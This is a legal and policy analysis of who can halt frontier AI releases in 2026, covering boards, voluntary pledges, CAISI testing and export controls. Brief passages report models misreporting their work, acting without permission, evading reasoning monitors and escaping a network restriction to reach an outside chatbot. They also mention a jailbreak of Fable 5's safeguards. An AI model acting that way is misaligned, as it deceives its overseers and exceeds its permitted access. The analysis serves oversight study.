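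If management ignored an order to halt, the Foundation could replace the operating company's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the CEO. An attorney general could also go to court, relying on the conditions and on the office's general authority over charities. A judge would probably take such a case seriously because the conditions state the committee's power explicitly. If the committee allowed the release, an attorney general would have a much weaker case, because the conditions let the committee stop a model but don't specify when it must.

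An outside evaluator has no right to enforce any of this. It can send its finding to the committee, and to the two attorneys general if its contract permits, but it cannot make them act.

### Anthropic's board and Trust after the share offering

Anthropic's board can stop a release even when the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require its approval. Delaware law puts a corporation's board in charge of its business, so the directors can overrule or replace the CEO.

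The Long-Term Benefit Trust works mostly through the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust held a special class of shares that let it elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The company, and stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement.

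Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. A listing does not by itself end a right to elect directors, but a company can rewrite its charter when it goes public. Anyone relying on the Trust should therefore check the current charter, not the 2023 description, for how many directors the Trust elects and what vote could remove that right. The Trust's powers over risk reports are easier to remove because they come from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after merely consulting the trustees.

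Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the business affects. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny holding, so the listing lets many more investors bring such a lawsuit.

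Shareholders who sued directors over a release would usually lose. Delaware law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. In practice, this rule probably does more to protect directors who anger investors by holding a model back than to restrain directors who release one. Members of the public cannot sue under it.

### Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

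In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, after its own testers found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that Anthropic offered access only to approved organisations. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers could use similar tools. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, so the company appears to have gone beyond what its rules required.

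OpenAI's safety team made the finding about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. The model misreported its work, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult. Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

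The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the gap at nearly two months. The new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

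Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 fell short. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withheld. In public comments on GPT-6.1, Jain referred to a "bar" but gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 cleared the bar or OpenAI lowered it.

Google made a similar announcement on 30 September. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and limit who could use it. Google DeepMind's framework allows this kind of release, because the governance function can approve a low-risk deployment, for example to a few trusted testers, even if the model has reached a critical level. Google made this choice itself and can also choose the date of any wider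 release.

### Does self-restraint work?

These decisions are evidence in the developers' favour. No regulator ordered any of the three, and each company gave up or postponed income from a model it had already paid to build. OpenAI has also interrupted work that the public would never have seen. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026 the company paused deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

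A company can also act faster than any outside authority. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A court would not have known about the problem by then.

A company can reverse its decision to withhold a model whenever it likes. It should be able to release a model it has repaired, but the same company sets the standard, checks the repair and decides how much to publish. Outsiders also hear mainly about the decisions that companies choose to announce. A launch that went ahead over the safety team's objections might never become public, so nobody can work out how often this happens.

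Waiting was also less costly for these companies because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell while it held back GPT-6.1, and Anthropic and Google could offer their restricted models to selected users. A harder test would be a company keeping its only competitive model off the market for many months while a rival sold an equivalent. Mythos comes closest, since Anthropic kept this unusually capable model from most customers even though its policy did not seem to require it. But all three frameworks now allow the company to consider rivals' behaviour, and Anthropic abandoned its unconditional commitment because it feared what competitors would do.

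The cases show that developers sometimes restrain themselves, but they are much weaker evidence that developers will do so when delay becomes very expensive. State laws that require developers to follow their published frameworks help somewhat, although a company can often change its framework first.

### Pell writes to Dunmore's board

Suppose Dunmore's framework forbids the release of a model whose safeguards let amateurs obtain detailed help with biological weapons. The CEO decides whether a model passes, and the board can reverse the decision. Pell should send its finding to every director as well as to the staff who hired it. Pell's contract bars disclosure outside the company. Directors are part of the company, but Pell's lawyer should check the contract's wording before Pell sends them the finding.

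A written warning gives the directors a personal reason to pay attention. If Dunmore is a Delaware corporation, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to monitor a central risk or ignore clear signs of trouble. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder alleged that the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell had no system for overseeing food safety. Contaminated products had killed three people, and Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case against the directors to proceed. These cases are hard to win and usually come after the harm, so a lawsuit would not stop the launch of Dunmore 4. The risk of being sued might still persuade a cautious director to insist on a retest with the filters switched on.

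The CEO could also ask the board to amend the framework so that a failed test counts only if the evaluator examined the complete system. That rule would be sensible if Dunmore had given Pell the complete system when Pell asked for it. If the board adopts the rule anyway and approves the launch, Pell can't appeal to anyone else inside the company.

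## Checking what US government testing can require

An evaluator that fails to persuade a developer's board might turn to the federal government, but the government's own testing team, CAISI, tests frontier models only by agreement and cannot stop a release. The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 says that its testing scheme authorises no licensing requirement. Even so, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by thirteen days that summer at the White House's request. Progressive and libertarian critics now argue that the United States licenses frontier models in practice.

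### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. By late November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

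The unit gained no new powers when it was renamed. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. The evaluations focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The unit is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which fits poorly with some people's expectation that it will act as a regulator.

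OpenAI and Anthropic announced agreements with the unit in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after public release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS.

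This access is probably better than most private evaluators get, but it gives CAISI only information. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and it mentions no duty on the developer to wait for a result or act on one. Congress has not given NIST the power to license or ban an AI model. If CAISI found that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still launch the model without breaking any CAISI rule.

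The unit's position inside the government is also weak. In April 2026, the White House asked one director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and SC Media reports that NIST's director took over as acting head.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals largely with defending computer systems against attack, but its third section covers the release of frontier models. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing scheme. They had to consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity,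 and the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. Under the final order, CAISI's parent department must be consulted, but the security agencies and the Treasury run the scheme.

The scheme applies to a "covered frontier model". The order tells the agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations and to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA then determines which models qualify. The definition doesn't depend on computing power or general ability. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without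 seeing the evidence.

For developers who choose to take part, the framework offers three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early, partly so that those partners can strengthen critical infrastructure.

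Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. Some news reports instead describe it as a period before public release. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order sets no default outcome if the government needs more than 30 days, and nothing requires the developer to wait.

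The most important clause for developers says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under that section, not under other laws, and a later clause preserves each agency's existing legal authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and nothing in the order's text prevented this.

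A developer could not sue to enforce the clause either, because under its terms the order, like most executive orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The president can also amend or revoke the order at any time.

### From a secret framework to a public pledge

In the week after the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, adds that the White House told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the three new agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, while OpenAI and other companies argued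 for preserving CAISI's role.

On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to ask that CAISI resume publishing (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The halt was not permanent, but criticism of a Chinese competitor's model is weak evidence that CAISI would be free to publish an adverse finding about an American one. Without publication, a developer that ignored such a finding would face much less pressure from customers and the press.

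In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the order had called for and declined to publish it. The main account is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which adds that several senators wrote to ask for details. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, says that the framework does not cover Chinese models. The secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. It also makes it hard to enforce, because an agency normally has to publish a general rule, and usually has to invite comments first, before the rule can bind companies. A document that skipped both steps, under an order that rules out licensing, would be a very weak basis for penalising a developer.

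Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the one-page text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
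3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The fourth promise comes closest to dealing with an adverse finding, and an outside evaluator could usefully quote it in a letter to directors. But its text doesn't require the company to fix a problem before releasing the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no test method. The signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu also notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings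 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the second layer can fail in the way critics of self-policing would expect.

A public pledge can have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken promise in a privacy policy as deception. A company that falsely told customers it used an independent evaluator might face a similar case. Such a case would punish the false statement, probably long after the launch. Vague promises such as "robust internal controls" would be hard to prove false.

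On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers and others, and report to the president and the White House chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the FTC and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its members keep their own agencies' powers, but a president can't give them new power over private companies by putting them on a committee. The task force may make it easier for officials to agree on a request to a developer. But it didn't give the government new legal authority to stop a release, and neither did the accord or, as far as anyone outside has described it, the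 August framework.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. The day before, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The framework under the June order did not yet exist.

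The reason was apparently the model's skill at hacking. A source told Axios that the model was "Mythos-like", referring to Claude Mythos Preview, which had alarmed officials in April. The source also said the government wanted to be sure that safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

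The model had not failed any published evaluation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the most powerful version did not cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The government's own testing may have produced a worse result, but the government has not released one.

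OpenAI complied on 26 June, and about 20 companies got access, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first, which would give officials a veto over individual customers. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times) also described the partners as approved. The press accounts fit better with the original request, which asked for government-approved partners. OpenAI did not name the customers, and it said this kind of process should not become the long-term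 default.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Officials evidently still relied on CAISI, even though they had told it to stop publishing a few weeks earlier. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a full launch. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies.

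OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. That day Altman said that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, without specifying them. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, also quotes him as approving of government testing if the process is "understandable, fair and quick". This process was quick, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was fair or made the model safer, because neither side has published the problems that officials raised or the changes OpenAI made in response.

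### What OpenAI would have breached by refusing

US government testing probably can't require anything of a developer. The June order disclaims any power to require approval, and the framework was unfinished. NIST's account of the testing agreements mentions no promise to delay a launch, although the agreements may contain one that isn't public. OpenAI's own framework allowed the release based on the company's interpretation of its tests.

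The remaining possibility is an older federal statute. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, two specialists in AI policy, looked for one in May 2026, when the administration was considering a compulsory review. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concentrates on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry to supply what national defence needs. Separate parts of the Act let the government put its own contracts first, subsidise production, and collect information from companies. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 for an order on AI testing that Trump later rescinded. Ball and Frazier think the Act is a poor fit even for compulsory disclosure of a model. In any case, officials could use a power to collect information to learn about a danger, but not to forbid the release.

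They briefly dismiss two other laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject the stretched reading that either would require. Their shortlist did not mention export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

So a refusal would have been lawful but risky. A competitor had just lost its newest products to a government order, and the same department could have issued another. OpenAI also had a contract to supply the Defense Department, which was fighting Anthropic in court after designating that company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI was weighing a threat, or at least a possible threat, and would have had no legal duty to hold back GPT-5.6 until officials issued an order under some statute.

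Such a request is also difficult to challenge because it is informal. Federal courts generally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request has none. The White House's statement that it had granted no permission would be a good defence in court. A developer's best counterargument might come from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it disliked and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors were formally free to ignore the lists, but the Supreme Court looked at how the system worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship. A developer could make a similar argument if it had evidence of a threat, but it would first have to persuade the court that releasing an AI model counts as speech, which is unsettled. A company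 is also unlikely to sue officials if it hopes for their quick approval.

### The argument over licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, all without authority from Congress. It worries most about favouritism. Officials could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested release its own. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure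 and court review.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes formal licensing but considers this "licensing system in disguise" worse in some ways. A regulator like the Food and Drug Administration has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. Here, Cato says, nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had made a similar complaint in June, describing a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

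The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that it neither requires nor grants permission. This correctly describes the law. The critics have less evidence about practice than their conclusions suggest. It comes mainly from two episodes within one month, and neither think tank cites a developer that refused a request and suffered for it. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. The Center for American Progress also says that the export controls contradicted the June order, but the order did not change agencies' other powers.

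Cato infers from the Anthropic case that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. But Cato also reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test its model and had been assured that it was safe. If so, cooperating with the tests did not protect the company, which is arguably a worse lesson for developers than the one Cato draws.

Unlike a licence, OpenAI's "green light" gave the company nothing to rely on. If the Commerce Department had restricted GPT-5.6 the following week, OpenAI could hardly have cited a clearance that the White House denied giving. "Licensing" therefore seems the wrong word for the legal position, though it fairly describes how the GPT-5.6 launch must have felt to OpenAI. The critics' strongest objection is to the secrecy, since the government could publish its standards and reasons and still keep the scheme voluntary.

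### The case for keeping it voluntary

Before any of this happened, Ball and Frazier made a more modest proposal. Developers would let CAISI test a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose important systems to attack, it would tell CISA. The head of CISA could then decide whether a serious incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments, businesses and others find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

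Under this plan, an adverse finding would trigger preparations for the release, and the developer could still launch on time. This works fairly well for cyber risk, because defenders can patch software once they know about a flaw, but much less well for biological risk, because a few weeks' notice does little to prepare a population for a new pathogen.

Ball and Frazier say the biggest "if" is whether developers will take part. They expect companies to agree because a cyberattack after an untested launch would be a public relations disaster, and because cooperation might head off compulsory rules. The GPT-5.6 case partly supports them, since a leading developer did accept a delay of about the length they proposed. But it did so under pressure from the action against Anthropic, and it also had to restrict its customers, which their plan did not include. The incentives they describe are also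 weakest when a developer expects a bad result, which is when testing matters most.

### A telephone call to Dunmore

Suppose Dunmore AI has an agreement with CAISI. Pell's contract prevents Pell from sending its report to CAISI, but Dunmore could ask CAISI to repeat the test on the complete system, and might do so if it is confident in its filters. CAISI's own agreements cover biological weapons, even though the June order defines covered models only by their cyber abilities. If CAISI agreed with Pell, Dunmore would have lost the technical argument, but it could still launch.

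Then suppose a White House official calls and asks Dunmore to limit the launch to twenty approved customers. Dunmore should ask for a written request that names the official making it, the finding behind it and the statute that would apply if Dunmore refused. Even a refusal to answer would be useful to know about. If the reply cites no statute, Dunmore can refuse without breaking federal law, though its lawyers will first want to find out what the Commerce Department is planning.

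## Using export controls to stop a release: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department acted without a developer's agreement on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models. Within hours, nobody could use them. The order lasted 18 days. It relied on a much broader reading of export law than the department had used before, and no court is known to have ruled on that reading.

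### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, as it had done with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

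On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) uses several press reports to reconstruct what followed. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had several calls with officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

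The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused after a very short negotiation.

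The order allowed American users to keep their access, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A network address or a payment card may show roughly where a customer is, but a Canadian engineer working in Ohio counts as foreign unless she is a permanent resident. Wilful violations of the export control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everybody and left its older ones running. UK AISI, which was still testing the two models, also lost access, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) noted. UK AISI is one of the few outside bodies able to check the models' safeguards, and doubts about those safeguards had prompted the order.

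### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Mythos returned first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from its licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it had a short list of known customers, whereas Fable was open to the public.

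Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that the company trained with the government's help. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming.

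Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for later models, according to the letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and "approve" is the word a licensing agency would use. Anthropic may have been willing to make most of these promises anyway, since it already shared models with government testers, but it negotiated them while its best products were off the market.

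### Was there an adverse finding?

Nobody has published a government evaluation in which Fable failed. The only known technical finding behind the order came from Amazon's research, and Amazon had no official role as an evaluator. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. Nolan could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Politico's source said that the government had asked for feedback, while Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice.

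Most of what the public knows about the research comes from Anthropic, which reviewed Amazon's report. The researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass was real but gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

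Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, reached a similar view and organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos argued that Fable could not search all of a large program such as the Linux kernel for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim it could. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into attacks that run without human help. The letter listed rival models with the same ability as Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi. More than 80 people signed at first, and nearly 150 had signed within two days. Stamos also worried about the effect on defenders, who look for the same flaws to fix them. He told Axios that the order set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*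 (2026)).

The signatories include people whose companies use these models, so they have an interest in keeping the models available. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison behind their main claim without Amazon's report, which is not public. With the report, the claim would be easy to test, because anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5.

The government can reasonably reply that a bypass matters because of what else it might unlock. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. An official who learns of one bypass may sensibly worry about others, and Sacks described the problem as the "operability of a cyber weapon". But nobody has shown that this bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities. Anthropic also pointed out that a rule recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every launch in the industry.

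In July Congress heard a different account from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have been more worried on 12 June than later, or its evaluation may have concerned the model's abilities and not the safeguards. It is hard to choose between these explanations without seeing what CAISI wrote.

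### Evidence, notice and appeal under export law

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce sends these letters fairly often, usually to stop an American firm from selling chips or chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as a familiar tool that had never been used so broadly.

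The letter cited two provisions. The first, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The second, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

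**Evidence.** The regulation sets no standard of proof for that risk, and Commerce does not have to show the company its evidence. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for restricting all foreigners worldwide because of a risk from a few countries' spies. The government could answer that a spy can work through an accomplice anywhere, so spies could get around a ban on a few nationalities.

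Commerce doesn't have to warn the company before it sends an "is informed" letter. But Section 4817 may require an earlier step, because it provides for controls on technologies identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) whether the department had followed the required process and who had carried out the technical evaluations. Kessler later testified that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He has a point about the use of a letter, because the statute gives informing a company that it needs a licence as an example of an interim control. But that doesn't settle whether the models first had to be identified as an emerging technology.

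A company can apply for a licence, or appeal within 45 days to the under secretary in charge of BIS. In this case the under secretary was Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter. Court review is also more limited than usual, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that the evidence was thin would not be enough.

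### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law covers physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreigner in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country, known as a "deemed export".

Fable's users receive its answers, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the customer doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. A judge would probably treat the bill as weak evidence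 of that, since members of Congress sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency already has, but the three opinions are stronger evidence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a subtler argument for the government, that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of its technology. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But BIS excludes object code, the version of a program that machines run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that people write. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

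In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority "plausible". Rozenshtein suggested that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That theory supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all use. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters let too many of those answers through, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

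Two Supreme Court decisions would help a challenger. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from *West Virginia* that a general system for approving models would need a new statute. The government would reply that one temporary letter to one company is a much smaller step than such a system, and that courts should be slow to second-guess security decisions. Even so, the strongest objection to the June order seems to be that remote use is not an export.

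### How far the power reaches

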